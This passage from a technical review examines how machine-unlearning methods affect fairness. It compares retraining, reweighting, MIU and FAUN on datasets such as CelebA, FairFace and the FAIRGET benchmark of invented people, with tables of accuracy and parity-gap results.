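| Waterbirds | 6.0% | 8.7% | 12.1 points | 100% | 100% |
| BAR | 3.8% | 30.3% | 2.9 points | 88.2% | 93.8% |
| Biased NICO++ | 8.3% | 23.0% | 12.4 points | 73.6% | 77.9% |

The Waterbirds test is weak because only one label remains after unlearning, so a model that always gave that label would have perfect retain and forget accuracy. The other two datasets are better evidence that CUPID forgets more thoroughly, though its retain accuracy is about 4 to 6 points lower than with retraining. CUPID also does not need access to the retain set.

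### Whether anyone measured fairness

*Fairness and Robustness in Machine Unlearning* (Tran and Woo, 2025) uses "fairness" in an unusual sense. Tran and Woo made networks forget the trucks in CIFAR-10. Their "fairness-gap" is the variance of the features at a given layer for the most varied category, minus the variance for the least varied one. They conjecture that a larger gap makes a network easier to fool with small changes to an image. The measure involves neither demographic groups nor accuracy, so a network could have a gap of zero and still misclassify every picture of one category.

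| Study | Forgetting | Accuracy on kept data | Equal treatment of groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | Yes | Yes, including unrelated datasets | No |
| Wu and Harandi | Yes | Yes | No, though they mention biased outcomes as a risk |
| Cheng and colleagues | Yes | Yes, with similar data separate | No, but they publish some relevant accuracies |
| Zheng and colleagues | Yes | Yes | No |
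| Kwon and colleagues | Yes | Yes | Only between backgrounds within the forgotten category |
| Tran and Woo | Yes | Yes | No |

Two of the experiments by Cheng and colleagues involve data about people, and their results show some of what measuring fairness would have revealed. One used ToxiGen, a dataset of machine-written sentences about 13 social groups. The team deliberately labelled all toxic sentences about LGBTQ people as normal, then trained a language model to classify sentences as toxic or normal. The model then had to forget the wrong labels.

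The two-phase method largely succeeded, but the share of harmless sentences about LGBTQ people that the model labeled toxic rose from 4.5% to 14.1%. With SalUn, it rose to 42.4%. Accuracy on all other sentences stayed at about 85% under the two-phase method. The team did not report how often the model wrongly flagged harmless sentences about each of the other groups, so the results do not show whether it ended up making this mistake more often for LGBTQ people.

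The other experiment used the same celebrity photographs as the CLIP study. A vision transformer classified faces under four labels, each combining gender with smiling or not smiling. The forget set was the women with one of these labels who were not marked "Young" and wore no glasses. The adjacent set was the other women with that label, and the remote set was everyone with the other three labels.

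| Method | Forgotten women | Other women with the same label | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 81.4% | 89.9% | 90.8% |
| Further training on kept data | 67.6% | 88.7% | 89.8% |
| Gradient ascent | 0% | 0% | 91.2% |
| DELETE | 0% | 0% | 94.0% |
| Two-phase method | 25.5% | 75.1% | 92.4% |

Before unlearning, the two kept sets differed in accuracy by 0.9 points. The two-phase method widened this gap to 17.3 points, and gradient ascent and DELETE to more than 90. Further training on kept data left the gap at 1.1 points but achieved little forgetting. The losses again fall on the people who most resemble the forgotten ones, although the kept sets are not complete demographic groups.

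The low accuracy on the forgotten women is also hard to count as a success. The model had no label for older women, so forgetting them meant getting their gender or expression wrong about three times out of four. The team did not retrain a model for this test, but a retrained model would probably label many of them correctly, just as the retrained network recognised many aquarium fish as fish.

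## Deleting training records that come mostly from one group

Deleting records that come mostly from one group can harm that group, because fewer of its members remain in the training data. Retraining from scratch does not prevent this, so an unlearning method that perfectly matches the retrained model will reproduce the harm.

### Who asks for deletion

There is little evidence on whether real deletion requests are skewed by gender, ethnicity or income. The best data concern search results, not training data. Since a court ruling in 2014, Europeans have been able to ask search engines to remove links from the results for their name. *Five Years of the Right to be Forgotten* (Bertram, Bursztein and colleagues, 2019) analysed these requests to Google, which covered 3.2 million web addresses. Google's reviewers sorted the requesters by role, such as private individual, minor or politician,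 but not by gender or ethnicity. The most obvious skew was towards heavy users, with 1,000 requesters, mostly law firms and reputation management agencies, accounting for 16% of the addresses.

De Min, Roy and colleagues (2025), in *Group-robust Machine Unlearning*, cite this study as evidence that requests are uneven, writing that 44.4% of requests to news websites relate to crime or professional wrongdoing. But people sent these requests to Google, and the figure describes what the articles were about, not who made the requests. Across all types of website, the share was about 17%.

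They also cite *To Be Forgotten or To Be Fair* (Zhang, Pan and colleagues, 2023) for the finding that wealthier and better-educated people are more likely to ask for deletion, but Zhang and colleagues assumed this and did not test it. One of their two sources is a 2001 paper about business planning in fast-growing family firms. The other appears to be the European Commission's *The General Data Protection Regulation* (2019), a survey of 27,524 people. Of those who had stayed in education until at least age 20, 53% knew what the GDPR was, compared with 36% of all respondents. Overall, 13% had used their right to deletion, but the survey's summary does not break this down by education or income.

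Large skews could still occur in particular cases. Oesterling and colleagues suggest that deletions could make a model worse for a group, which might lead more of its members to leave, but nobody has shown that this happens. The experiments on skewed forget sets show how skewed deletion requests would affect a model, but not how common such requests are.

### Early experiments on tabular data

Zhang and colleagues describe their study as the first on how unlearning methods affect fairness. They trained small neural networks on three datasets common in fairness research. The networks predicted whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year (Adult), whether a customer will open a term deposit (Bank), and whether a criminal defendant will reoffend (COMPAS). The study compared full retraining with SISA, which trains separate models on shards of the data, and with AmnesiacML, which records how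 much each small batch of training data changes the weights. To delete a person's data, AmnesiacML subtracts the changes from every batch that included it. The result is approximate because later batches started from weights that the deleted data had already influenced.

Deleting 1% to 20% of the records at random had no clear effect on fairness under any method. Retraining after deleting half of the records from one group, such as women, changed fairness only slightly, and AmnesiacML gave similar results.

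The fairest results in nine of ten tests came from a version of SISA that puts the records of people most likely to request deletion into the same shards, so that fewer shards need retraining. The tests measured fairness by disparate impact, which is the rate of favourable predictions in the disadvantaged group divided by the rate in the other group, with an ideal value of 1. Deletion changed accuracy by less than 5%.

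Zhang and colleagues leave the cause to future research. One possible explanation is that a model trained on a shard containing only women's records cannot learn to use gender as a predictor, because gender never varies within the shard. If so, part of the benefit would come from how the developer arranged the data, not from the deletion. The arrangement also requires knowing in advance which group will ask for deletion. Ordinary SISA is not reliably fairer than retraining. In tests by Oesterling and colleagues, its results varied a lot and sometimes showed a larger disparity.

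### A deletion method with a fairness proof

Oesterling and colleagues train the original model with a penalty for unfairness, and then delete records in a way that takes the penalty into account. The penalty is

L_fair = [ (1/(n_a·n_b)) · Σ_i Σ_j 1(y_i = y_j)·(s_i − s_j) ]².

Here i indexes the people in group a, j indexes those in group b, and n_a and n_b are the group sizes. Each person has a true label y and a score s, which is a weighted sum of their features. The term 1(y_i = y_j) is 1 if the two people have the same label and 0 otherwise, so the penalty compares the scores of people with the same label in different groups. It is meant to bring the model closer to equalized odds.

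The penalty is only a rough substitute for equalized odds, because differences between the groups' scores can cancel out before they are squared. Suppose each group has one person who would repay a loan and one who would not. In group A, the person who would repay scores 1 and the other scores −1. In group B, the scores are reversed. A lender who approves everyone with a positive score is right about everyone in A and wrong about everyone in B. But subtracting B's scores from A's gives 2 for the people who would repay and −2 for those who would not, which add up to zero, so the penalty is zero. In practice, the ordinary training loss penalizes such a model for making so many mistakes.

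The penalty also makes deletion more complicated. Earlier methods with proofs assume that the loss is a sum with one term per record, so the developer can subtract the deleted person's term. With the penalty, the deleted person appears in comparisons with many other people, and removing them changes the size of their group. Oesterling and colleagues calculate all these changes and then take a single Newton step:

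θ_new = θ − H⁻¹g.

Here θ is the original weights, g is the gradient of the loss on the remaining records, and H is a matrix that describes the curvature of that loss. The gradient of the full loss was zero after the original training, so g reflects only the effect of removing the deleted record. For a model with one weight, a gradient of −0.02 and a curvature of 0.5 would raise the weight by 0.04. If the loss were exactly quadratic, the step would reach the retrained weights. Because it isn't, a small difference remains, and the team hides it by adding random noise to the training objective, which makes the result (ε, δ)-indistinguishable from retraining.

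The proof requires a linear model, a convex loss with a limited slope and smoothly changing curvature, and features scaled so that each person's feature vector has a length of at most 1. Its guarantee is weaker for small groups. The limit on the remaining error includes the term 8(n − 1)/n_a², where n is the number of records and n_a is the size of the deleted person's group. With 10,001 records, this term is 0.0032 for a group of 5,000 but 8 for a group of 100. If the limit on the slope and the length of the weights are both 1, the limit on the error is about 25 times as high for the smaller group. The true error may be far below the limit, but a developer relying on the proof would have to add more noise to give the smaller group the same guarantee.

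A second theorem, on fairness, bounds how much larger the equalized odds gap can be after unlearning than after retraining with the same penalty. The bound shrinks towards zero as the dataset grows. The retrained model could itself be unfair, so the theorem doesn't guarantee that the unlearned model is fair.

The team tested the method on COMPAS, Adult and a survey of American high-school students, with race as the protected attribute. They deleted records at random, only from the minority group, or only from the majority group. In all three settings, the equalized odds gap stayed close to that of fair retraining, and deletion was 2 to 20 times as fast as retraining. The gap was also smaller than with methods not designed for fairness, but part of that advantage comes from the fairness penalty in the original training.

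The exception was deleting a tenth of the Adult dataset, all from the minority group. That group makes up only about 10% of Adult, so almost none of its records remained, and fair retraining and the new method both gave erratic results. Methods without the penalty became fairer as minority records were deleted from Adult, so a skewed deletion does not always harm fairness.

Oesterling and colleagues found that fairness and deletion each reduce accuracy somewhat but do not conflict directly. A stronger fairness penalty restricts the model, and more noise for deletion makes it less precise. To keep accuracy at a given level, a developer who wants more of one must accept less of the other.

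The proof does not extend to large neural networks. Their losses are not convex, so retraining may lead to many different solutions, and a single step from the old weights may not land near any of them. The curvature matrix would also have more than 100 trillion entries for a network with 11 million weights. One workaround is to train the network with differential privacy and apply the deletion method only to a linear final layer. However, earlier research that Oesterling and colleagues cite found that differential privacy can conflict with group fairness.

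### Deleting most of a small group

De Min and colleagues studied this problem using ResNet-18, a common image network. In their main example, the network decides whether a person in a CelebA photograph is blond. Blond men make up only 0.8% of the training photographs, while women who are not blond make up 44%.

The team deleted 90% of the photographs of blond men and 90% of those of women who were not blonde, then retrained the network. Blond men then made up 0.1% of the remaining photographs, and accuracy on new photographs of blond men fell by about 20 points. The share of women who were not blonde fell to 7%, but accuracy on them hardly changed. When the team deleted 90% of the photographs of blond men and no others, accuracy on blond men fell from 41% to 25%. Overall accuracy stayed at 95.9%, so it did not reflect this drop.

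Accuracy on blond men was low from the start, probably because the network had learned to use signs of gender to predict hair colour. Blond men are the examples for which this gives the wrong answer, so with fewer of them in the training data, training does less to correct the habit.

Accuracy can also fall sharply for larger groups. FairFace, a collection of faces labelled by age and ethnicity, has 63 combinations of the two, so even a large group is a small part of the dataset. De Min and colleagues count African Americans aged 20 to 29 among the larger groups. When they deleted 90% of this group's images and retrained a network to recognise age, accuracy on the group fell from 69% to 37%, about twice the loss for blond men.

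### Making the remaining records count for more

One remedy is to retrain on the remaining data but sample more often from the group that lost records. Each record's weight is the number of records in its group before deletion divided by the number afterwards. The chance of drawing a record during training is proportional to its weight.

Suppose a dataset has 100 records from one group and 900 from everyone else, and 90 of the 100 are deleted on request. Reweighting gives each of the group's 10 remaining records a weight of 100/10 = 10 and leaves all other records at 1. The group then keeps its original 10% share of the total weight (100 of 1,000) instead of falling to 1.1% (10 of 910).

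The table shows accuracy on new images from the group that lost records. For Waterbirds, that group is waterbirds photographed on land. The last column is for group-DRO, an established method that gives more weight during training to the groups on which the network does worst. The original accuracies differ slightly between rows because the team ran each experiment separately.

| Group | Share deleted | Original | Retrained | Retrained with reweighting | Retrained with group-DRO |
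|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA, blond men | 50% | 40.6% | 34.4% | 41.3% | 63.1% |
| | 90% | 41.1% | 25.4% | 35.9% | n/a |
| Waterbirds, waterbirds on land | 50% | 56.6% | 49.4% | 51.6% | 83.1% |
| | 90% | 55.9% | 41.7% | 43.0% | n/a |
| FairFace, African Americans aged 20–29 | 50% | 71.2% | 58.7% | 69.6% | 57.4% |
| | 90% | 69.0% | 37.1% | 53.9% | n/a |

After half of the group's records are deleted, reweighting restores all the lost accuracy on blond men and most of it on FairFace. It also works on MultiNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs, where accuracy on the affected group falls from 59.3% to 50.8% after plain retraining but only to 58.8% with reweighting.

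Reweighting helps less when few records remain. After 90% deletion, it recovers about two thirds of the loss on CelebA, half on FairFace and a tenth on Waterbirds. The Waterbirds group had only 56 training pictures, so six remain, each with a weight of about nine. Reweighting restores the group's influence on training but not the variety of the deleted pictures, so the network trains repeatedly on the same six and, according to De Min and colleagues, overfits to them.

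De Min and colleagues prefer reweighting to group-DRO partly because group-DRO lowered overall accuracy on FairFace by 5.8 points. They also object that on CelebA and Waterbirds it raised accuracy on the deleted records above the original level, which makes it an awkward standard for judging whether other methods forget. But the higher accuracy doesn't mean that group-DRO fails to forget. The network was retrained without the deleted records, and on CelebA it recognised more of them because it had become better at recognising blond men in general.

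Group-DRO treated groups much more equally than reweighting did on two of the three datasets. It cut the equalized odds gap from 24.2 points to 12.5 on CelebA and from 26.2 to 7.3 on Waterbirds. With reweighting, the gaps were 23.9 and 28.3.

### Approximating the result without retraining

Reweighting can also be part of an approximate method. De Min and colleagues designed one called MIU, short for "mutual information-aware machine unlearning". It uses mutual information, a measure of how much one thing reveals about another, which is zero if the two are independent. A small additional network estimates how much the image features reveal about a person's group, meaning the combination of label and protected attribute, such as "blond" and "male". MIU then minimises the sum of three terms:

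1. The retaining term is the ordinary training loss on the reweighted retain set, which keeps the network accurate.
2. The unlearning term is the estimated mutual information between features and group on the forget set. Lowering it makes the features of deleted records less informative about both the label and the protected attribute.
3. The calibration term is λ times the squared difference between the new and original networks' mutual information on the reweighted retain set. It discourages changes in how the network represents the people who remain.

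The theory behind the unlearning term does not quite fit the main experiments. In these, the whole forget set comes from one group, such as blond men, so the features can't add any information about a record's group and the true mutual information is zero. The published pseudocode avoids this problem by training the estimator on all groups and comparing each deleted record's real group with one chosen at random. In effect, MIU makes the features of deleted records less typical of their group.

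Retraining took 30 passes through the data, and the team limited the approximate methods to 10. They compared MIU with three other methods. L1-sparse trains further on the retain set while pushing many weights towards zero. SalUn trains selected weights on random labels for the forget set. SCRUB moves the network's outputs on the forget set away from the original ones while keeping them similar on the retain set.

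The table gives the results when half of the group is deleted and every method uses reweighting. "Group" is accuracy on new images from the affected group. "Closeness" is 100 minus the average difference from reweighted retraining across six measures. These are accuracy on the retain set, the forget set, all new images and the affected group, plus the equalized odds gap and a membership inference test.

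| Method | CelebA group | CelebA closeness | Waterbirds group | Waterbirds closeness | FairFace group | FairFace closeness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reweighted retraining | 41.3% | 100 | 51.6% | 100 | 69.6% | 100 |
| L1-sparse | 34.8% | 97.4 | 53.7% | 94.7 | 67.0% | 97.3 |
| SalUn | 41.1% | 96.1 | 39.0% | 85.8 | 63.7% | 97.2 |
| SCRUB | 43.0% | 98.6 | 44.3% | 94.5 | 70.2% | 98.7 |
| MIU | 41.3% | 99.0 | 53.7% | 96.9 | 70.3% | 98.7 |

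MIU has the highest closeness on CelebA and Waterbirds and ties with SCRUB on FairFace. Without reweighting, MIU still leads on CelebA (98.0) and Waterbirds (95.3), but L1-sparse scores higher on FairFace, at 98.3 against MIU's 98.1.

The CelebA scores are weak evidence of forgetting, because the original network would score as well as MIU without unlearning anything. Both have a closeness of 99.2 when calculated from the published averages. The published score for MIU is slightly lower because the team calculated the differences separately for each run. The original network had barely memorised the deleted photographs, as it classified 41.9% of them correctly, compared with 40.6% of new photographs of blond men. The test is more informative with 90% deleted, since the same calculation gives 96.4 for the original network and 99.2 for MIU.

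The membership inference test is also uninformative on two of the datasets, CelebA and FairFace. It classified about 98% of the deleted records in CelebA and about 99% in FairFace as training data even for the reweighted retrained network, which had been trained without them.

A more useful check is whether a network is more accurate on the deleted records than on new images from the same group. If it has forgotten the records, the two accuracies should be similar.

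| Network | Waterbirds, deleted | Waterbirds, new | FairFace, deleted | FairFace, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 84.5% | 56.6% | 79.0% | 71.2% |
| Reweighted retraining | 59.5% | 51.6% | 69.3% | 69.6% |
| SCRUB with reweighting | 66.7% | 44.3% | 73.4% | 70.2% |
| MIU with reweighting | 54.8% | 53.7% | 71.6% | 70.3% |
| MIU without reweighting | 53.6% | 53.8% | 74.7% | 66.1% |

MIU with reweighting does well on this check. SCRUB still recognises a far larger share of the deleted waterbirds than of new ones, so it has probably not forgotten them fully. The same may be true of MIU without reweighting on FairFace, where the difference is 8.6 points, about as large as in the original network. De Min and colleagues attribute MIU's high forget accuracy to the calibration term, which restores accuracy on the group, but that should raise accuracy on new images as much as on deleted ones.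 The evidence is limited because the figures are averages of three runs that varied by several points, and the Waterbirds forget set has only 28 images.

MIU also works less well for larger deletions on FairFace. With 90% of the group deleted and reweighting added, its forget accuracy was 67.1%, compared with 53.6% for reweighted retraining. The other methods were similar or worse. L1-sparse scored 74.5%, close to the original network's 77.5%.

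### Whether reweighting meets all three aims

Retraining with reweighting comes close to complete forgetting, because the network never trains on a deleted record. It doesn't meet the strict definition of exact unlearning, which says the result must depend only on the retain set, because the group weights depend on how many people each group had before the deletion. One person's effect on these counts is usually tiny. A developer could remove it by choosing each group's target share in advance, for example from population statistics, instead of copying the shares in the original dataset.

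Accuracy is the easiest aim to meet. Deleting half of the group's records changed overall accuracy on new images by at most 0.5 points on all three datasets.

Reweighting does not correct unequal treatment, because it is designed to preserve how the original network treated groups, whether or not that was fair. After reweighting, the CelebA network still classifies almost six in ten blond men as not blond. The difference between men and women in how often it predicts blond hair is 18.8 percentage points, compared with 18.7 originally.

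Protecting one group can also leave another worse off. On FairFace, the lowest accuracy for any group was 9.4% originally, 8.3% after plain retraining, 6.1% after reweighted retraining and 16.3% with MIU. Figures for such small groups are noisy, but reweighting does give the other groups a smaller share of training than plain retraining does.

Reweighting also has practical drawbacks. The exact version requires full retraining, and both versions require a group label for every remaining record. Many developers do not have these labels, and collecting people's ethnicity to handle privacy requests fairly creates a new privacy risk. De Min and colleagues suggest that software could instead discover the groups from the data, but they have not tested this.

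The method also stops working if everyone in a group asks for deletion. The weight would then be the original number of records divided by zero, and no examples would remain to receive it. To keep the model accurate for that group, a developer would need new data from people willing to provide it.

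## Forgetting fictitious people in models that read images and text

Retraining without the deleted records can leave a model more biased than before. In *Unlearning Under Imbalance* (2026), Orsingher and colleagues taught two multimodal language models, which read images and text and answer in text, about thousands of invented people. The models were Alibaba's Qwen2.5-VL-7B and Hugging Face's Idefics3-8B. When they repeated the training without half of the right-wing men, Qwen's demographic parity gap rose from 4.25 points to 30.42. For people the model has never seen, this gap is the difference between how often it calls men right-wing and how often it calls everyone else right-wing.

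The table gives the gap in points before and after retraining without half of each group.

| Group | Qwen, original | Qwen, retrained | Idefics3, original | Idefics3, retrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right-wing men | 4.25 | 30.42 | 7.08 | 22.00 |
| Adults with low net worth | 4.35 | 17.65 | 0.78 | 12.99 |
| Single Asians | 4.64 | 6.36 | 9.08 | 8.18 |
| Tall women | 6.99 | 14.89 | 1.43 | 22.46 |

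The top two rows show the team's main tests, and retraining made parity worse in all four of those results. In the other four results, it improved parity only for single Asians on Idefics3, and only slightly. The paper's supplement swaps the figures for the top two groups, so it is unclear which increase belongs to which group, but the gap grows for both.

### A balanced population of invented people

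Researchers use invented people because they rarely know which private individuals appear in a model's original training data, or how often. *Benchmarking Vision Language Model Unlearning via Fictitious Facial Identity Dataset* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2024) introduces FIUBench, a benchmark that gives a finished model extra training (fine-tuning) on 400 people with artificial faces and made-up health and criminal records, then makes it forget 5% of them. FIUBench also makes it practical to retrain a reference model, because the developer only has to repeat the fine-tuning without the forgotten people.

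Ma and colleagues want a model to forget the private facts linked to a face but still be able to describe the face. Anyone who shows the model a photograph can already see what the person looks like, and erasing visual features would damage the model's general ability to interpret images.

FIUBench chooses the people to forget without regard to their group. Orsingher and colleagues built a larger benchmark, FAIRGET, to study forgetting requests skewed toward particular groups. It has 4,000 people, 40,000 images and 225,000 questions. The team generated more than 450,000 faces, used an automatic classifier to estimate each one's age, gender and ethnicity, and selected equal numbers from each combination.

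They then used fixed rules to give each person a name, birthplace, job and other details. They avoided profiles written by a language model because these tended to repeat the same answers, such as one city for many people, so a model could score well by guessing the most common answer.

Some details depend on a person's appearance. For example, birthplace depends on ethnicity, and education depends on age. But everyone over 14 has an equal chance of each political leaning, so gender doesn't predict political leaning in the full dataset. If a model links the two after unlearning but didn't before, the skewed deletion is the likely cause.

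Each test pairs a visible trait, such as being a man, with one described in text, such as being right-wing. In the single-group tests, the forget set contains 10%, 50% or 90% of the data for people with both traits. In a more mixed test, the forget set covers 10% of all the invented people, with three quarters of that 10% from one group.

Testing parity on unseen people matters because a model can reproduce memorised answers about people in its training data. A model that had memorised every profile in a dataset where men and women are equally often right-wing would show no parity gap on these people, even if it called every unfamiliar man left-wing.

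### Why exact forgetting can create bias

A simple example with two political leanings shows how the gap arises. Suppose the training data cover 100 men and 100 women, and half of each group is right-wing. If 25 right-wing men ask for deletion, 25 of the remaining 75 men (33%) are right-wing, compared with 50% of the women. A model that predicted leanings in proportion to these shares would have a parity gap of about 17 points. A model that always predicted the more common leaning would never label a new man right-wing. If it still labelled half of new women right-wing, its gap would be 50 points.

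Retraining worked correctly in this example, because the model learned the patterns in the remaining data. The conflict therefore comes from using the retrained model as the reference, and approximating that model more closely cannot remove it.

A different reference model could be trained with each remaining right-wing man counted twice, as in the reweighting that De Min and colleagues proposed, which would restore the 50% share. Orsingher and colleagues report no results for such a model, so it's unclear how much of the 30-point gap would remain.

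Fairness does not require any wrong answers in this case. In the lending example, demographic parity conflicted with accuracy because one group repaid more often. In FAIRGET, men and women are equally likely to be right-wing before the deletions, so a model that ignored gender when guessing would be fair and lose no accuracy on new people.

The gap does not grow steadily with the size of the deletion. When the team retrained Qwen without single Asians, the gap was 9.85 points after a 10% deletion, 6.36 after 50% and 29.59 after 90%. The dip at 50% suggests that differences of a few points may be due to chance.

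### How FAUN works

Orsingher and colleagues also propose an approximate method, FAUN, which tries to forget individuals without teaching the model anything about their group. It works on activations, the lists of numbers that a layer of the network computes as it processes an input. The basic procedure has three steps:

1. **Average.** FAUN records the average activation for each forgotten person and the average for the retain set.
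2. **Steer.** It takes a question about a retained person and shifts the activation towards a forgotten person's average.
3. **Train.** It adjusts the weights so that the model still gives the retained person's correct answer.

For example, suppose the model must forget Ben and remember Anna, who lives in Lisbon. FAUN prompts the model with a question about where Anna lives, steers its activation to resemble Ben's, and trains it to answer "Lisbon". This answer is right for Anna but probably wrong for Ben. After many such examples with different retained people, activations like Ben's no longer lead reliably to his details. Because training changes the weights, the developer doesn't need to steer activations afterwards.

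The shift in the second step is

h ← h + α(f_i − r),

where h is the activation for the retained example, f_i is the average for forgotten person i, r is the average for the retain set, and α sets the strength.

This basic version can create the same kind of bias as retraining. If most of the forgotten people are right-wing men, their averages contain features common to men. The model is then trained to give retained people's answers whenever those features appear, and right-wing men are now underrepresented among the retained people. As a result, it may not only forget Ben but also learn a rule about men in general.

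FAUN therefore removes the group's features from f_i and r before calculating the shift. It uses principal component analysis (PCA) to find perpendicular directions that describe how the activations vary, then measures how far the average of the whole forget set lies from the overall average along each direction. Differences between individuals should largely cancel out in the forget set's average, while features that most of them share should remain. FAUN discards the directions along which the two averages are furthest apart.

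Suppose each activation had three numbers, the overall average were (0, 0, 0), and PCA returned the three axes. If the forget set averaged (0.9, 0, 0), FAUN would treat the first axis as group information. If the retain set averaged (−0.1, 0, 0) and a forgotten person were at (1, 0.6, −0.4), the full shift from the retain average to that person would be (1.1, 0.6, −0.4). The filter would remove the first axis and leave (0, 0.6, −0.4), which still points towards the person but no longer towards the group.

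Unlike MIU and reweighting, this filter doesn't need group labels, but it needs a forget set with many different people. If only one person asked for deletion, the average of the forget set would be that person's average, and the filter would discard the directions that identify them best.

The published pseudocode also differs from the description. It keeps the directions with the lowest values instead of those closest to zero, so it would keep a strong group direction whose value was −0.9. The sign of a PCA direction is arbitrary, so this could matter a lot, though the team may have run the experiments with correct code.

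The team tested the parts of FAUN separately by making Qwen forget half of the right-wing men. The simple filter in the middle row applies PCA to the forget set alone and discards the directions along which the set's members vary least.

| Version | Forget accuracy | Retain accuracy | Parity gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steering without a filter | 31.44% | 58.25% | 23.32 |
| Steering with a simple filter | 38.66% | 62.94% | 18.28 |
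| FAUN | 34.83% | 57.59% | 0.16 |

About 18 of the 23 points of improvement in parity come from using the forget set's average to choose which directions to discard. The full filter is much fairer than unfiltered steering but forgets slightly less, with forget accuracy 3.4 points higher.

### Forgetting, accuracy and parity together

Orsingher and colleagues compared FAUN with several other methods. SimNPO, from *Simplicity Prevails* by Fan, Liu and colleagues (2024), lowers the probability of the answers to be forgotten. An earlier method lowered each probability relative to the original model's, which could waste training on answers the model had barely learned. SimNPO drops that comparison and adjusts for the length of each answer. The random-label method trains the model on wrong answers about the people to be forgotten. MIU makes a network's features less informative about a person's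 group. It had an advantage because it used group labels.

These are the results for Qwen when half of the group is forgotten.

| Model | Right-wing men: forget | Retain | Parity gap | Low-net-worth adults: forget | Retain | Parity gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 74.91% | 67.24% | 4.25 | 74.57% | 67.23% | 4.35 |
| Retrained | 17.20% | 67.63% | 30.42 | 17.05% | 66.26% | 17.65 |
| MIU | 16.93% | 68.09% | 13.62 | 22.19% | 68.62% | 11.70 |
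| SimNPO | 42.79% | 61.77% | 6.61 | 42.31% | 60.51% | 7.30 |
| Random labels | 39.77% | 58.96% | 2.51 | 43.93% | 64.12% | 10.91 |
| FAUN | 34.83% | 57.59% | 0.18 | 41.97% | 63.84% | 7.10 |

On right-wing men, FAUN nearly eliminates the parity gap, but it falls short on forgetting and on keeping accuracy. The model still answers 34.83% of questions about the forgotten people correctly, about twice the retrained model's 17.20%. Its accuracy on retained people is 57.59%, 10 points below the retrained model's. The retrained model gets some questions about the forgotten people right because it can guess answers such as a person's gender.

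For adults with low net worth, FAUN and SimNPO are nearly equal on forgetting and parity, although FAUN's retain accuracy is 3 points higher. Both have a wider parity gap than the original model.

The results for Idefics3 also vary between the two groups.

| Model | Right-wing men: forget | Retain | Parity gap | Low-net-worth adults: forget | Retain | Parity gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 71.21% | 64.78% | 7.08 | 69.08% | 64.97% | 0.78 |
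| Retrained | 17.94% | 60.77% | 22.00 | 18.38% | 63.98% | 12.99 |
| MIU | 29.50% | 63.03% | 8.49 | 53.80% | 64.98% | 12.80 |
| SimNPO | 33.97% | 53.60% | 25.19 | 33.70% | 51.12% | 4.90 |
| Random labels | 20.84% | 37.11% | 15.61 | 34.22% | 53.60% | 6.58 |
| FAUN | 29.78% | 50.83% | 1.02 | 31.97% | 52.47% | 6.35 |

In their discussion, Orsingher and colleagues compare FAUN's parity gap of 6.35 for adults with low net worth with SimNPO's gap of about 25 for a different group, right-wing men. The correct comparison for right-wing men is 1.02 for FAUN against 25.19 for SimNPO, which favours FAUN even more. For adults with low net worth, FAUN's gap is 6.35 and SimNPO's is 4.90, so SimNPO is slightly fairer.

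The models forget half of a group in eight tests, including those on single Asians and tall women. FAUN's parity gap is smaller than the retrained model's in all eight, but smaller than SimNPO's in only five and the original model's in only four. FAUN does worst on tall women with Idefics3, where its gap is 10.57 points, compared with 1.43 for the original model and 0.29 for SimNPO. The team tried several settings for each method and reported the best run, so small differences are weak evidence.

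FAUN does well in some of the harder tests. When Qwen had to forget 90% of the adults with low net worth, forget accuracy was 26.59% with FAUN and 35.82% with SimNPO, and FAUN's parity gap was 1.07 points. In the mixed test, where a quarter of the forgotten people came from other groups, FAUN's gap was 8.15 points, against 20.22 for SimNPO. But when Qwen had to forget 90% of the single Asians, MIU was better than FAUN on forget accuracy (18.88% against 39.66%), retain accuracy (68.07% against 62.70%) and parity gap (3.45 points against 4.80).

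### The loss of general ability

Forgetting also made Qwen worse at tasks unrelated to the invented people. The team measured this with MME (Fu, Chen and colleagues, 2023), a set of yes-or-no questions about images. The perception part, scored out of 2,000, covers tasks such as counting objects and recognising landmarks. The cognition part, scored out of 800, covers common sense, arithmetic, translation and computer code. Random guessing would score about 750 on perception and 300 on cognition.

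| Model, after forgetting half of the right-wing men | Perception | Cognition |
|---|---|---|
| Original (nothing forgotten) | 1,462.0 | 671.8 |
| SimNPO | 1,276.0 | 478.6 |
| FAUN | 1,249.0 | 485.7 |
| Random labels | 1,174.0 | 375.3 |
| Gradient difference | 854.7 | 246.4 |

FAUN removed half of Qwen's advantage over guessing on cognition and 30% of it on perception. Gradient difference, which combines gradient ascent on the forget set with ordinary training on the retain set, lowered the cognition score below that of guessing. Orsingher and colleagues attribute the losses to the retain set, which contains only invented people, so nothing in the unlearning process preserves other skills. Adding general questions about images to that set might reduce the damage.

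Lee, Jang and colleagues (2026) argue in *AIM* that developers often no longer have the images in the retain set when a deletion request arrives. FAUN trains on retained examples, so it could not run without them. *AIM* presents an alternative that doesn't use retained images and relies on the finding that, inside the fine-tuned models, questions about identity cluster by person, while questions about what an image shows cluster by type of question. This suggests that a method could suppress identities and leave visual skills largely intact.

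### How an average hides the trade-offs

Orsingher and colleagues rank the methods by an "average gap", which combines six measures and is better when lower. Five are differences from the retrained model in accuracy on the forget and retain sets, in the probability assigned to correct answers on each set, and in a membership inference score. The sixth is the parity gap, which they compare with zero because the retrained model is a poor standard for fairness.

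The table breaks down the score for Qwen and right-wing men into its six components. These are calculated from the published results, with probabilities converted to percentages.

| Component | MIU | SimNPO | FAUN | Retrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forget accuracy | 0.3 | 25.6 | 17.6 | 0 |
| Probability on forget set | 3.6 | 14.9 | 14.1 | 0 |
| Retain accuracy | 0.5 | 5.9 | 10.0 | 0 |
| Probability on retain set | 7.1 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0 |
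| Membership inference | 23.8 | 9.6 | 10.0 | 0 |
| Parity gap | 13.6 | 6.6 | 0.2 | 30.4 |
| Average gap | 8.14 | 10.50 | 8.72 | 5.07 |

MIU and FAUN have similar averages for very different reasons. MIU almost matches the retrained model's accuracy but does badly on membership inference and parity. FAUN has almost no parity gap but forgets much less and loses more accuracy on retained people. A developer with a legal duty to delete data would weigh these results differently from one mainly worried about political stereotypes.

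The retrained model would have the best average, 5.07, despite having the widest parity gap. Parity is only one of six components, so 30 points of bias add just 5 points to the score. The original model, which has forgotten nothing, would score 16.10. That is slightly better than the 16.17 for LUNAR, another method that steers activations, which reduced retain accuracy to 16.67%.

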